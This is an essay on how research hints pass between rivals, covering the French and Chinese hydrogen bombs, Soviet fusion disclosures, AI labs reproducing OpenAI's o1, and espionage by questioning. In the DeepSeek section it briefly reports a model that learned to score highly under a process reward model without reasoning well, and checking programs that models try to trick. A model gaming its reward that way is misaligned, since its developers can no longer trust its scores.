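Every country after the United States knew that a hydrogen bomb could be built, and France and China had three examples from the start. Yet China needed less than a third as long as France to build one. Bethe called China's speed a puzzle he couldn't solve. Chinese accounts say that a group led by the physicist Yu Min found the idea behind the bomb independently in 1965. Whether or not those accounts are right, knowing that others had built a hydrogen bomb can't explain why China was so much faster than France.

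According to Pierre Billaud, a senior French weapons scientist, his colleague Michel Carayol worked out the right idea for a hydrogen bomb in April 1967 and wrote it up, but the people in charge of the French program didn't recognize its importance. They were still discussing several other ideas that September. Then William Cook, who had run Britain's hydrogen bomb work in the 1950s, gave the French military attaché in London information confirming that Carayol was right. France then concentrated on Carayol's idea and tested a bomb on August 24, 1968, about eleven months later.

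If this is accurate, it is the clearest example of a hint that selects one idea from a list, because the French had already thought of the idea Cook confirmed. Ruth gives Pavel the same kind of help when she tells him which of his eight approaches works. If Bethe was right about where the British got the idea, Cook's knowledge traced back to fallout from a Soviet bomb.

Other accounts differ about who deserves the credit. Alain Peyrefitte, the former minister responsible for atomic research, gave the main credit to another physicist, Roger Dautray, in a 1976 book. Billaud, who had been involved in the disputes himself, wrote partly to correct this version. The details of what Cook said also come from the French side. Some writers connect Cook's help with Britain's attempt to join the European Common Market, which President de Gaulle vetoed that November, but a political motive wouldn't show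 how useful the information was.

Billaud also disagreed with Bethe about the cause of the delay. He blamed weak political support and poor organization in the early years, when France was giving priority to its atomic bombs. His explanation fits Kidder's suggestion that a long delay doesn't prove ignorance of the idea. The eight and a half years also don't measure how much time an earlier hint would have saved, because a French scientist who learned the secret in 1961 might not have found anyone willing to fund the work.

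Cook's confirmation saved France at most the time it would otherwise have taken to settle on Carayol's idea. France already had Carayol's paper, so that might have been a few months. Pressure to decide was also growing, because de Gaulle wanted a hydrogen bomb quickly and China had tested one in June 1967.

But a few months could have mattered a lot, because France tested its bombs in the Pacific in seasonal campaigns. It held no tests in 1969, for budget reasons, and resumed in May 1970. If the program had missed the 1968 campaign and the government had still cancelled the 1969 one, a short delay in choosing the idea would have delayed its test by about twenty-one months. The government might, however, have found the money for tests in 1969 if it still lacked a hydrogen bomb. So a reasonable estimate of the time Cook saved France is between almost nothing and nearly two years.

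### Fusion power, where the speakers wanted to be believed

Governments also kept fusion energy research secret in the early 1950s. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, came to Britain with the Soviet leaders Khrushchev and Bulganin and lectured at Harwell, the British atomic research center. He described Soviet experiments that heated a gas by passing a powerful electric current through it. His listeners learned that the Soviets were pursuing an approach Harwell was also working on in secret.

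Kurchatov gave them some negative knowledge too. The Soviet experiments had produced neutrons, which seemed to show that the gas was hot enough for fusion, but the neutrons came from another process. Harwell was then preparing a large machine called ZETA, which produced neutrons soon after it started up in 1957. Harwell announced the result in January 1958. Its director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90 percent certain that the neutrons came from fusion caused by the heat of the gas, but within months his own scientists found that they did not.

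Harwell's physicists knew about this danger and tried to check for it. The warning may have made them more careful, but they still made the mistake. A scientist can remember a rival's dead end and still believe that his own results are different. The lecture probably had more effect on secrecy, because it made it harder for Britain and the United States to justify hiding work that the Soviets discussed in public. Both countries opened up their fusion research in 1958.

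The second Soviet disclosure changed what other countries built. Soviet physicists had been developing the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot gas in a magnetic field, since the 1950s. They reported encouraging results at a conference in Britain in 1965, but many Western physicists didn't trust their measurements. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet work, announced temperatures of around ten million degrees at Novosibirsk in August 1968. The figures were much better than those from comparable Western machines, and many listeners again doubted them.

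Artsimovich then invited a British team to Moscow to measure the temperature with its own laser equipment. The team brought about five tons of apparatus and by the summer of 1969 had confirmed the Soviet figures. Princeton, which had spent most of two decades on a different kind of machine, converted its largest one into a tokamak and had it running by May 1970. That was about twenty-one months after the Novosibirsk conference and less than a year after the British measurements. Other laboratories in the United States and Europe also turned to tokamaks.

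This is good evidence that an experienced group can change direction quickly. Princeton's physicists already had the magnets, the power supplies and years of practice with hot gases. Once convinced, they didn't need a long apprenticeship in Moscow. If they had believed the Soviet results in 1965, they might have started up to three years earlier, although the results were less impressive then. Their doubts may have delayed them more than the conversion did.

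But Artsimovich did much more than give a hint. He presented results, the Soviets had published their designs, and he let foreigners check the most important claim on his own machine. A competitor who wanted to protect a lead would do none of these things. So the case is probably close to an upper limit on how much a rival can gain from talk about research direction, at least when the rival already has most of the skill.

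### Comparing the cases

| What the hearers learned | What they already had | What followed | Time from hint to result | Main doubt about the time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The atomic bomb exists (1945) | Six years of work on fission | Heisenberg's lecture | 8 days | He may have known the answer already |
| Fuchs's patent (1948) | Early hydrogen bomb research | Soviet memo with the full idea | Nearly 6 years | The patent may have played little part |
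| The American test (1952) | Their own first hydrogen bomb, nearly ready | Soviet memo, then a test | 14 months, then 22 more | The designers may have found the idea anyway |
| Debris from the Soviet test (1955) | A British program under way | British test | 2 years | It rests on Bethe's memory |
| Rudakov's lectures and paper (1976) | Working laser fusion groups | Osaka and Garching showed they knew the idea | About a year | Garching may have known it before |
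| Cook's confirmation (1967) | The right idea, among others | French test | 11 months | France might have chosen the idea soon anyway |
| Kurchatov's warning about neutrons (1956) | Years of work on the same approach | Harwell made a similar mistake | None | The warning may have led to better checks |
| Tokamak results at Novosibirsk (1968) | Experienced groups with large machines | Princeton's tokamak | 21 months | The Soviets gave far more than a hint |

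The Fuchs patent, the fullest technical disclosure from a spy, took the longest to produce a result, while Cook's brief confirmation came less than a year before a successful test. This is what we would expect if absorptive capacity matters more than the amount disclosed. The Soviets in 1948 couldn't yet tell that the patent was important, whereas the French in 1967 had a short list of ideas and needed someone to point to one. Pavel is closer to the French because he has his own list of approaches.

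Eight cases can't establish a rule, and they are not a fair sample, because people usually record a hint only after something has come of it. If a physicist heard a remark abroad in 1965, spent three months on it and gave up, he probably didn't write a memoir about that, and no historian has had a reason to look for him. Even the two least successful hints in the table are known because of what happened later. Historians study the Fuchs patent because the hydrogen bomb eventually worked, and they remember Kurchatov's warning partly because Harwell's mistake was so public.

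Some successful hints must be missing as well. A scientist who got his best idea from a rival may prefer not to say so, or may have forgotten where he heard it. Weapons laboratories keep their records secret for decades, and the people who talk about the work often want credit for themselves or their service. Khariton, for instance, had a reason to play down outside help, and Barkovsky to emphasize it.

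The cases show that a result can follow a hint within months, but not how often that happens. To find out, a historian would need a list of foreign visits and lectures made before anyone knew which would matter, and would have to trace what came of each one, including the many that probably led nowhere.

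## What AI laboratories have worked out from each other's hints

AI research provides some of the evidence that the weapons programs lack. In September 2024 OpenAI announced a new kind of language model and kept its method secret. Within weeks, researchers elsewhere published guesses about the method, before they could know who was right, so the wrong guesses are on record too. Four months after the announcement, two Chinese companies matched the model's main results, and both explained how they did it.

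### What OpenAI made public

The model, o1, writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Earlier models could produce one too, but they often carried a mistake through to the end, whereas o1 was much better at detecting the mistake and trying something else.

OpenAI's announcement of September 12, 2024, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, gave a lot of results but very little detail about the method. Many of the results came from AIME, an exam for strong high school mathematicians in the United States.

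| What OpenAI disclosed | What a rival could take from it |
|---|---|
| Large-scale reinforcement learning teaches the model to use its chain of thought | Which family of methods to try |
| The training is "highly data-efficient" | It may not need an enormous set of problems |
| A chart of AIME scores rising steadily with more of this training | Spending more on it keeps paying off |
| A chart of AIME scores rising with more time spent on each answer | Long, expensive answers are worth having |
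| The limits on scaling differ from those of pre-training | There is another way to improve a model besides making it bigger |
| A few chains of thought, as samples | The model doubts itself and backtracks in ordinary language |
| AIME scores of 74 percent with one try, 83 percent by majority vote of 64 tries, and 93 percent when a "learned scoring function" ranks 1,000 tries | OpenAI has trained something to judge answers |
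| In a programming contest, choosing submissions with tests and a learned scoring function added nearly 60 points | Such a judge is useful |

OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the size of the model, the training problems or the approaches it had dropped. Its charts gave no figures for computing power. Customers could use an early version, o1-preview, the same day, but they saw only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI explained that it wanted to keep the raw reasoning unaltered so that it could monitor the model, and it also cited user experience and competitive advantage. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the last reason to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on the reasoning. In October three of o1's developers gave a public talk, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). Judging by the company's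 own summary, the talk covered much the same material.

### What outsiders guessed

Some people had been guessing since November 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI had a secret project called Q-star. Q is a standard symbol in reinforcement learning, and A-star is a well-known search algorithm, so they thought the name might mean OpenAI had combined the two.

After the announcement, people disagreed even about where the training examples came from. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote within days that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step reasoning written by people.

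A team based mostly in Shanghai kept a public record of its attempt to work out the method. The first part of *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) covers the weeks up to October 8, during which the team made four attempts to construct long chains of thought. It had studied OpenAI's samples closely, including the words that marked a change of mind, such as "wait" and "alternatively." Its main attempt combined a process reward model, a tree of reasoning steps, and a way to turn the tree into one long chain of thought.

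A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while a simpler method checks only the final answer. If a model makes an error in line three of a proof, the process reward model should give that line a low score. In tree search, the system tries several next steps at each point, estimates which look promising, and explores those further. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had used tree search to beat the best human players.

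By December other researchers had turned these ideas into a general plan for reproducing o1. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) proposes that a developer prepare a model, design a reward, use search to find good solutions, and train the model on what the search finds.

These were sensible guesses. In 2023 OpenAI researchers led by Hunter Lightman had published a well-known paper in favor of scoring each step, and Lightman went on to work on o1. OpenAI also mentioned a learned scoring function twice in the announcement. It had used that function to choose among finished answers, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that something similar guided the model's reasoning or its training.

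Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who had taken seriously the idea that o1 used search in September, argued in an essay in early December that it simply writes one long chain of thought. DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't publish their methods until more than a month later, so a careful reader could correct the guess without them.

OpenAI has never published o1's method, so nobody outside the company can say for certain that those who guessed it used search were wrong. In January 2025, outsiders learned that a laboratory could get similar results without search.

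### The two answers of January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, from a course on how developers train such models, describes R1 as a "surprisingly fast o1 replication." DeepSeek also released the weights and a paper on the method.

The paper's most informative experiment was R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its existing base model without first training it on examples of good reasoning. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using the right format. During training, the model's chains of thought grew longer, and it began to recheck its own work. Its score on AIME rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent. R1-Zero also had problems, such as switching languages in the middle of a solution, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a small set of readable examples.

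The reinforcement learning used a formula that DeepSeek had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. As the *Reasoning Models Tutorial* explains, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward *r*. The training then works out how much better or worse that answer did than the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

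Suppose the model writes sixteen answers and four are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets a value of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones and less likely to write ones like the wrong ones. The older method needed another large model to estimate how well an answer was going, and dropping that model saved a lot of memory.

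If all sixteen answers are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Someone could explain the formula in conversation, but the method works only with a large set of problems that the model can solve some of the time, and that set has to change as the model improves.

*DeepSeek-R1: Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* also reports two failures. DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models, but found it hard to define a step and to label steps as right or wrong, and the model learned to get high scores without reasoning well. They also tried tree search, but could not train a good enough model to judge which branches were promising. They cautioned that others might still make these methods work.

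Most outside guesses centered on these two methods. A laboratory that followed the roadmap of December 2024 could have spent months on approaches that DeepSeek had already tried and dropped. After January 2025 it could read about both failed attempts without repeating them, though another team might not have had the same difficulties.

Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Like R1's developers, Moonshot's did not use tree search, process reward models or a model to estimate how an answer was going. The lecture from the RLHF Book emphasizes how Moonshot's developers chose training problems. They scheduled problems by difficulty, removed those the model no longer learned from, and raised the maximum answer length in stages. Moonshot published a detailed report but not the weights.

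OpenAI had reported 74 percent for o1 on the 2024 AIME. R1 scored about 80 percent and k1.5 scored 77.5. The exam was public by then, and it covers only one kind of reasoning, so the scores don't show that the models were equally good at everything.

### How one researcher read the hints

Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot, posted an account in Chinese of how his team arrived at its k1.5 model. It is one of the few first-hand descriptions of a competitor studying OpenAI's hints. Sung studied public talks by two OpenAI researchers, Noam Brown and Hyung Won Chung. Brown had described how much game-playing programs improve when they have time to think. Chung, whose slogan was "Don't teach. Incentivize," had argued that rewarding a model for succeeding works better than showing it each skill.

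Sung concluded that his team should reward the model for correct final answers, let it make mistakes along the way, and leave it to find its own way of thinking, rather than build a search procedure around it. Neither talk explained how OpenAI had trained o1. Chung's was about a general attitude to research, which many listeners could have accepted without acting on it.

Sung also wrote that the idea wasn't new to Moonshot. More than a year earlier, one of the company's founders had trained a small model to do long arithmetic by writing out every step, and it had worked strikingly well. The company put long reasoning aside, mainly because of the cost. Moonshot therefore learned from the o1 announcement that a method it had seen work on a small scale was worth paying for on a large one.

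Sung's account has the same weakness as the memoirs of bomb designers. He wrote it after the project had succeeded, so he may have remembered the talks that agreed with what his team eventually did and forgotten the others. Anyone who believed in search could have found support for it in Brown's lecture. The Shanghai team could watch the same talks, but it started by building trees.

### Why it took only four months

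DeepSeek and Moonshot may already have been close to building a model like o1 when OpenAI announced it. DeepSeek had its formula by February 2024, and that August it published a system for mathematical proofs that combined reinforcement learning with tree search. On November 20, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, it released a preview of R1 based on a smaller model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in January that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, which gave DeepSeek credit but also reminded people that OpenAI had found them first.

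The idea of using reinforcement learning on chains of thought was hardly a secret. *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3*, an online post, describes countless discussions of it in 2022 and 2023, and asks why no competitor did it at a decent scale. This is a problem for the view that rivals learn the same things anyway. If the idea was obvious and the payoff large, several laboratories should have had a model trained this way before September 2024, but none had released one.

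Another possibility is that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this, but Fortune (2025) reports that he gave no details. Such training was technically possible. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Part 2, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained a model on examples they got from o1 through OpenAI's paid service, and it beat o1-preview on AIME. They wrote that many other groups were doing the same, often without disclosing it.

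Their result also shows how a quick success can mislead people about what a rival has inferred. The Shanghai team's first report described an elaborate search for the method, and its second got a striking score by copying. An outsider who saw only the scores in late 2024 might have thought that several groups had discovered how OpenAI trained o1, when some had only used o1 itself.

DeepSeek denied that it had trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, though it acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model could include text from other companies' models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes two outside researchers. Huan Sun found the denial as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't copied, but said that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggest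 its recipe is good enough without OpenAI's examples.

The remaining explanation is the hint. OpenAI had spent heavily to learn what it revealed. Brown told Sequoia Capital, an investment firm that interviewed o1's researchers, that the path had never been clear and that much of the research over several years hadn't worked out. The company's leaders had kept funding it anyway. After September 2024, a manager at another laboratory needed less faith to fund similar work, because two charts showed that the spending would probably produce results.

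Press reports about Q-star circulated for ten months before the announcement, and no competitor released a comparable model in that time. By late December, after the announcement, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had all shown early reasoning models. This suggests that the hint helped competitors more than the rumors had, but other things changed in those months too. DeepSeek finished the much stronger base model for R1 only around the end of 2024, so it could hardly have released R1 a year earlier even if OpenAI had told it everything.

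An unnamed source has also said that OpenAI's staff believed other leading laboratories had already worked out something similar, when those laboratories were well behind. The story is unconfirmed, but if it is true, OpenAI gave away more than it meant to because it assumed its rivals already knew. Ruth's employer could make the same mistake, since a laboratory can't easily check what its competitors know.

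### An estimate for GPT-3

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much time the o1 announcement saved anyone. Ben Cottier attempted one for an earlier model, GPT-3, in the 2022 Rethink Priorities study *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a long paper in May 2020 but kept the weights private, and Cottier looked at how other groups acquired similar models.

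He first estimated when experts would have expected such a model. One extrapolation of the growth in computing power gave a date 25 months after GPT-3 appeared, another gave a date two months after, and a researcher's offhand remark suggested about twelve months after. He weighted these at 30, 50 and 20 percent, so his central estimate was that GPT-3 came about eleven months early (0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9).

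His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90 percent range of one to eighteen months. He couldn't separate the effects of the paper, the publicity and any inside information. A DeepMind researcher told him that colleagues had started building larger language models before GPT-3, and that GPT-3 then gave them "an organizational push." The estimate rests on a few conversations and dates, and its range is too wide to settle the argument.

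Cottier ranked publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the factor that most sped up its imitators, ahead of donated computing power and free software. Excitement rose most when people began posting examples of what they had done with the model, some time after the paper came out. Google and DeepMind were apparently held back because they hadn't seen how useful such a model would be. Smaller groups were short mainly of chips and secondarily of engineering skill, which publicity alone couldn't provide.

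The o1 case fits this pattern fairly well. The charts and the product gave capable laboratories a reason to invest, while the remarks about method suggested a research direction and may also have misled them. The announcement more likely saved DeepSeek and Moonshot months than years, given how much they had already done.

### How much of the work fits in a sentence

The studies of lasers and sapphire suggest that DeepSeek would have needed help from someone who had built o1, but nothing in the public record indicates that it had any. One reason may be that several of the important decisions could be stated briefly, as a rough sorting shows.

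| Part of the work | Can a sentence convey it? |
|---|---|
| Reward the final answer and ignore the steps | Yes |
| Don't bother with tree search | Yes |
| Let the answers get long | Yes |
| Pick problems the model solves some of the time | The principle, but not the problems |
| Write checking programs that the model can't trick | Partly, since each new trick needs its own fix |
| Keep a training run going on hundreds or thousands of chips | No, though a company can publish the software |
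| Have a strong base model to start from | No |
| Judge whether a disappointing run needs a repair or more time | Mostly not |

The work described in the rows near the bottom took DeepSeek years. The company reports that R1-Zero's training lasted only 198 hours on 512 chips, but that leaves out the base model, the failed attempts and the staff who knew how to run it. For a later stage of R1's training, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them for reasoning. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* quotes the policy analyst Wendy Chang, who says that many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks weren't new, but that combining them was "a remarkable feat." A rival could have heard about all of those tricks in conversation and still been unable to combine them.

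Hints are easier to use in AI than in laser building. Programmers can copy code exactly, whereas no two laser builders filed quite the same electrode. A team can also test a model overnight to see whether a change helped. Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley reported producing a similar effect, for about $30, in a small model trained on a number game. Collins's laser builders had no comparable success with written sources. But the Berkeley model could do little except play the game, and a team learns very little from a cheap experiment about how to keep a large training run from failing.

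Engineers also turn some of this skill into software, much as manufacturers built some of it into the machines that copy DNA. Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a set of tools for training large models, and several of the groups in Cottier's study used it. A student who had reproduced GPT-2 said that a high school student could train a large model with this code and enough money. One of the engineers who used the tools on a larger model found that they ran fast but were frustrating and slow to adapt.

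At the largest scale, AI research resembles the weapons programs, because few people have the experience and a mistake wastes weeks of expensive computing. A laboratory that already works at that scale, as DeepSeek did, is closer to France in 1967, which had the skill and a list of ideas to choose from.

### What laboratories hide now

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and design and described its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left all of this out, citing competition and safety. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning. DeepSeek then let anyone read R1's full reasoning, and in February 2025 OpenAI began to show a more detailed version of the reasoning of a newer model, o3-mini. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) treats this as a response to DeepSeek. Later that year, Google and Anthropic began showing summaries in place of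 most of the raw reasoning they had shown before.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, but it does less to stop hints like the one rivals got from o1. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the first day, and its rivals still learned that the training worked. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to withhold the scores and the product too, which a company that needs customers can't do for long.

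A later case suggests how hard it is to tell inference from independent work. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. It described its method only as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Google announced the same score two days later, too soon to have learned anything from OpenAI's announcement. In November DeepSeek published a model that reached a similar standard and explained its training, in which one model grades proofs and another learns to find faults in its own. The July results may have encouraged DeepSeek, or it may have been working toward this since its 2024 proof system. Since OpenAI hasn't published its method, nobody outside the company can tell whether DeepSeek found the same one.

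Laboratories that guessed wrong in 2025 and 2026 have mostly not said so. A company gains little by announcing that it spent six months following a competitor's misleading phrase, so the wrong guesses from those years will be harder to count than the public guesses about o1.

### When AI systems run the experiments

A secret protected by skill is less safe if software can supply that skill. AI systems now write code and run experiments, which could speed up both the search for the right idea and the work of building on it. These two speedups have opposite effects on what a hint is worth. In the earlier example, Pavel's team had twelve ideas to test at three weeks each, Ruth's hint narrowed them to three, and building on the right one took another 30 weeks.

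| What becomes ten times faster | Total time without the hint | Total time with the hint | Time saved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.5 weeks | 36 weeks | 13.5 weeks | 27% |
| Building only | 22.5 weeks | 9 weeks | 13.5 weeks | 60% |
| Testing only | 32 weeks | 30.6 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 4% |
| Both | 5 weeks | 3.6 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 27% |

If building gets faster but testing doesn't, the hint saves as many weeks as before, and those weeks make up most of the project. If testing gets faster, the team can find the right idea almost as quickly without Ruth's hint. If both get faster, the hint saves only about ten days. But if Ruth's laboratory is also working ten times faster, it makes as much progress in those ten days as it used to make in 13.5 weeks, so she has given away as much of her lead as before.

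Testing may not speed up that much. An AI system can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but it can't make the chips run faster. If a three-week test takes one week of programming and two of computing, programming ten times faster shortens the test only to 2.1 weeks, and the hint still saves about nine and a half weeks. In this situation, a laboratory short of chips would gain the most from hints, because it doesn't have enough computing power to try everything.

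The evidence so far is about smaller jobs. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a system that tries to reproduce published results from research that applies machine learning to scientific problems. The system marks the work complete only when every result on a list has accepted evidence, nothing on the list is still in progress, and a final report exists, so the AI's own claim to have finished isn't enough. A run can also end with a documented failure. This is a good way to turn an explicit description into working code, but the AI starts from a whole paper, whereas Ruth gave Pavel a few sentences.

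Systems like this could still let more people use a hint. A small group that understands what Ruth said, but has nobody to write the training code, might now be able to try it. It would still be short of chips, the main obstacle in Cottier's study.

Automated research may also change what happens to negative knowledge. In *Colombo* (2026), a system for mathematical research, a central program assigns lines of work to separate units, which report on their progress, including why an approach stalled or failed. The central program uses these reports to decide what to try next, and can keep the useful parts for later projects. Ruth's colleagues may forget why they gave up cutting the long jobs into pieces, but such a system would have the reasons on file. A researcher who reads these files will know about many more dead ends than she ran into herself, so she could give away more of them at dinner.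 Pavel's laboratory might have its own files by then, which would give him less reason to ask.

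## What questions, emphasis and silence give away

A question can show what the asker lacks, what he already assumes and what he thinks is worth knowing. When Pavel asked at dinner whether Ruth's team cut its long jobs into short pieces, he revealed that he had thought of doing this, had probably tried it, and didn't know whether it could work. When he asked how many practice jobs the training took, he assumed that the training works with enough of them, and he was apparently trying to work out the cost.

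Ruth could understand all this because she had worked on the same problem. That also made her a good person to ask, so Pavel had to reveal the most to the people whose answers would help him most.

### What a nod is worth

Information theory measures an answer in bits. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit if yes and no were equally likely beforehand. Picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits. Pavel's team had twelve ideas for stopping its training runs from collapsing, and log₂ 12 is about 3.6, so four well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to find the right one.

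He would first ask whether the answer is among a certain six ideas. Whether Ruth says yes or no, six are left. A second question would leave three, and one or two more would identify the right one. At three weeks a test, his team would have needed 19.5 weeks on average to find it without help. After at most four answers from Ruth, the team would need only three weeks to test the one idea left.

This works only if he asks the right questions. If the chance of a yes is *p*, the answer gives him on average

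−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

| Pavel's question | Chance of a yes | Average information |
|---|---|---|
| Is it one of these six? | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| Is it one of these three? | 1 in 4 | 0.81 bits |
| Is it this one? | 1 in 12 | 0.41 bits |
| Is this kind of training difficult? | Certain | 0 bits |

If he simply names his ideas one after another, he will need more than six questions on average, and possibly eleven.

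The waiter at the conference dinner couldn't have asked any of these questions, because he had no list of ideas to divide. A beginner who had somehow collected 4,096 possibilities would still have 256 left after four perfect questions. A nod therefore helps an expert far more than a novice, because the expert has already done most of the work of finding the answer by the time he can ask about it.

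But to ask whether the answer is among six of his ideas, Pavel has to name them, and Ruth then knows half his list. He can reveal less by asking about a category, such as whether the trouble lies in the scoring, if that category happens to cover half his ideas.

### Answering with a nod or a correction

In January 1985 Peter Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, was visiting China. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Investigation of Peter Lee* (2001), he met Chen Nengkuan, a scientist from the academy responsible for China's nuclear weapons, in a Beijing hotel room. Chen said he had classified questions and Lee could answer by nodding yes or no. He then drew a hohlraum, a device that American scientists used in laser fusion experiments to simulate nuclear detonations, and asked about it. Lee later confessed that he had known the answers were classified.

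The next day Lee went to another hotel, where a group of Chinese weapons scientists was waiting. One of them was Yu Min, the physicist whom Chinese accounts credit with the idea behind China's hydrogen bomb. Lee answered questions for two hours. He had limited himself to nods for one evening at most, and now he drew hohlraums himself and talked about problems the United States was having with its weapons tests.

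Chen's drawing shows how much an expert can learn from a nod. Lee didn't have to describe anything, because Chen had already put what he knew or suspected on paper. Lee could have learned from the same drawing how far the Chinese had got, which an American weapons laboratory would have liked to know. But he did not confess to the meetings until 1997, so his own side got no benefit from the questions for twelve years.

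American officials disagreed about how much Lee gave away. Department of Energy experts concluded in 1998 that his information had been of "significant material assistance" to the Chinese program. The Justice Department's lead lawyer on the case thought its significance was questionable, because the government had declassified what Lee admitted disclosing before anyone discovered the crime. But the declassification doesn't settle what the information was worth in 1985. The Senate report supports the Department of Energy's conclusion, but it was written to criticize the Justice Department for offering Lee a lenient plea bargain. Seven Chinese scientists wrote a letter denying that Lee had discussed anything classified, but the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Scientists Defend Southland Spy* described the letter as part of an apparently government-orchestrated effort.

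A question can also move a speaker from a harmless subject to a sensitive one. In May 1997 Lee lectured in Beijing about a project he had worked on that used radar to study the ocean surface. When someone asked how the work applied to hunting submarines, he showed an image of a ship's wake, drew a graph, and told the audience where to filter the data to make a wake easier to find.

In the 1970s the American government considered giving France this kind of help as a matter of policy. American law restricted what officials could tell another country about weapon design. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman reported, after interviewing more than a hundred former officials, that American officials had got around this through "negative guidance." French scientists would describe what they were doing or planning, and Americans would tell them whether it was the right direction. Burr (2011),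 in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*, compares this to twenty questions and quotes Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, explaining in 1973 that the Americans could criticize French work by saying, "That's the wrong way."

Twenty yes-or-no answers can in principle distinguish among about a million possibilities, but telling a designer that his approach is wrong eliminates only that approach. This was the least valuable of the remarks Ruth might have let slip about Pavel's eight approaches. The French could have learned more by submitting a detailed design and hearing which part was wrong, but the design would have told the Americans a good deal about the French program.

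Nobody outside the two governments knows how much negative guidance France received. The documents in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* show that the French defense minister, Robert Galley, asked for it on a warhead trigger in the summer of 1973, but not that he got it. In 1975 one of Kissinger's aides told the French that the law was an obstacle and that the White House had promised only to look at the problem. The American government said in 1989 that its cooperation with France had always been legal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, Ullman himself conceded that the exchanges had mostly avoided weapon design.

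Even the White House may not have known what American scientists told French colleagues over lunch and dinner once they had permission to talk. Ullman's interviewees had no confidence that anyone knew. A government can list the documents it has handed over, but it has no similar record of reactions such as a raised eyebrow.

### Twenty-two questions for Niels Bohr

The fullest record of a foreign scientist being questioned about the bomb dates from November 1945. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had taken part in theoretical discussions of the American project during the war and was back at his institute in Copenhagen. Yakov Terletsky, a Soviet physicist working for the secret police, visited him on November 14 and 16, pretending to be just passing through. Beria, who oversaw the Soviet atomic project, told Stalin in a memo that Igor Kurchatov and other scientists had prepared the questions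 in Moscow.

There were 22 of them. The Soviet transcript, in the University of Maryland's *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945), gives Bohr's answers at length.

| What Terletsky asked about | What Bohr answered | What the question may have given away |
|---|---|---|
| How the Americans separated uranium 235 | By diffusion and by a magnetic method, probably in combination | The Soviets were still comparing methods |
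| Whether a reactor could use ordinary water to slow its neutrons | It wasn't practical, and the Americans used graphite | They hoped to avoid a more expensive material |
| How many neutrons each split atom releases | More than two, but he couldn't give exact numbers | They lacked measurements they trusted |
| How often atoms of uranium and plutonium split on their own | Too seldom to matter | They suspected that it could spoil a bomb |
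| Whether the bomb worked by compressing its material | "There is no need for this" | They had heard or guessed that it did |

Bohr also said that he had never seen any of the plants and didn't know their design or size. He had heard, without confirmation, that the Americans removed plutonium from their reactors once a week. He said he did not know what the bombs dropped on Japan were made of.

*Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning* (Kurchatov, 1945) divides the questions into those about the main directions of the work and those about physical data and constants. Kurchatov wrote that Bohr had given definite answers to the first group, and that the answer about separating uranium had "completely satisfied" Isaak Kikoin, the physicist who had asked for it. He didn't say how Bohr had answered the second group. The transcript suggests this was because Bohr supplied few numbers.

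This is a good example of research direction passing between scientists without the data, although most of it was already public. In August the American government had published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, which described both methods of separation and the graphite reactors. Bohr could still have eased some of the Soviets' doubts about the report, because they had less reason to suspect him of trying to mislead them than to suspect the American government.

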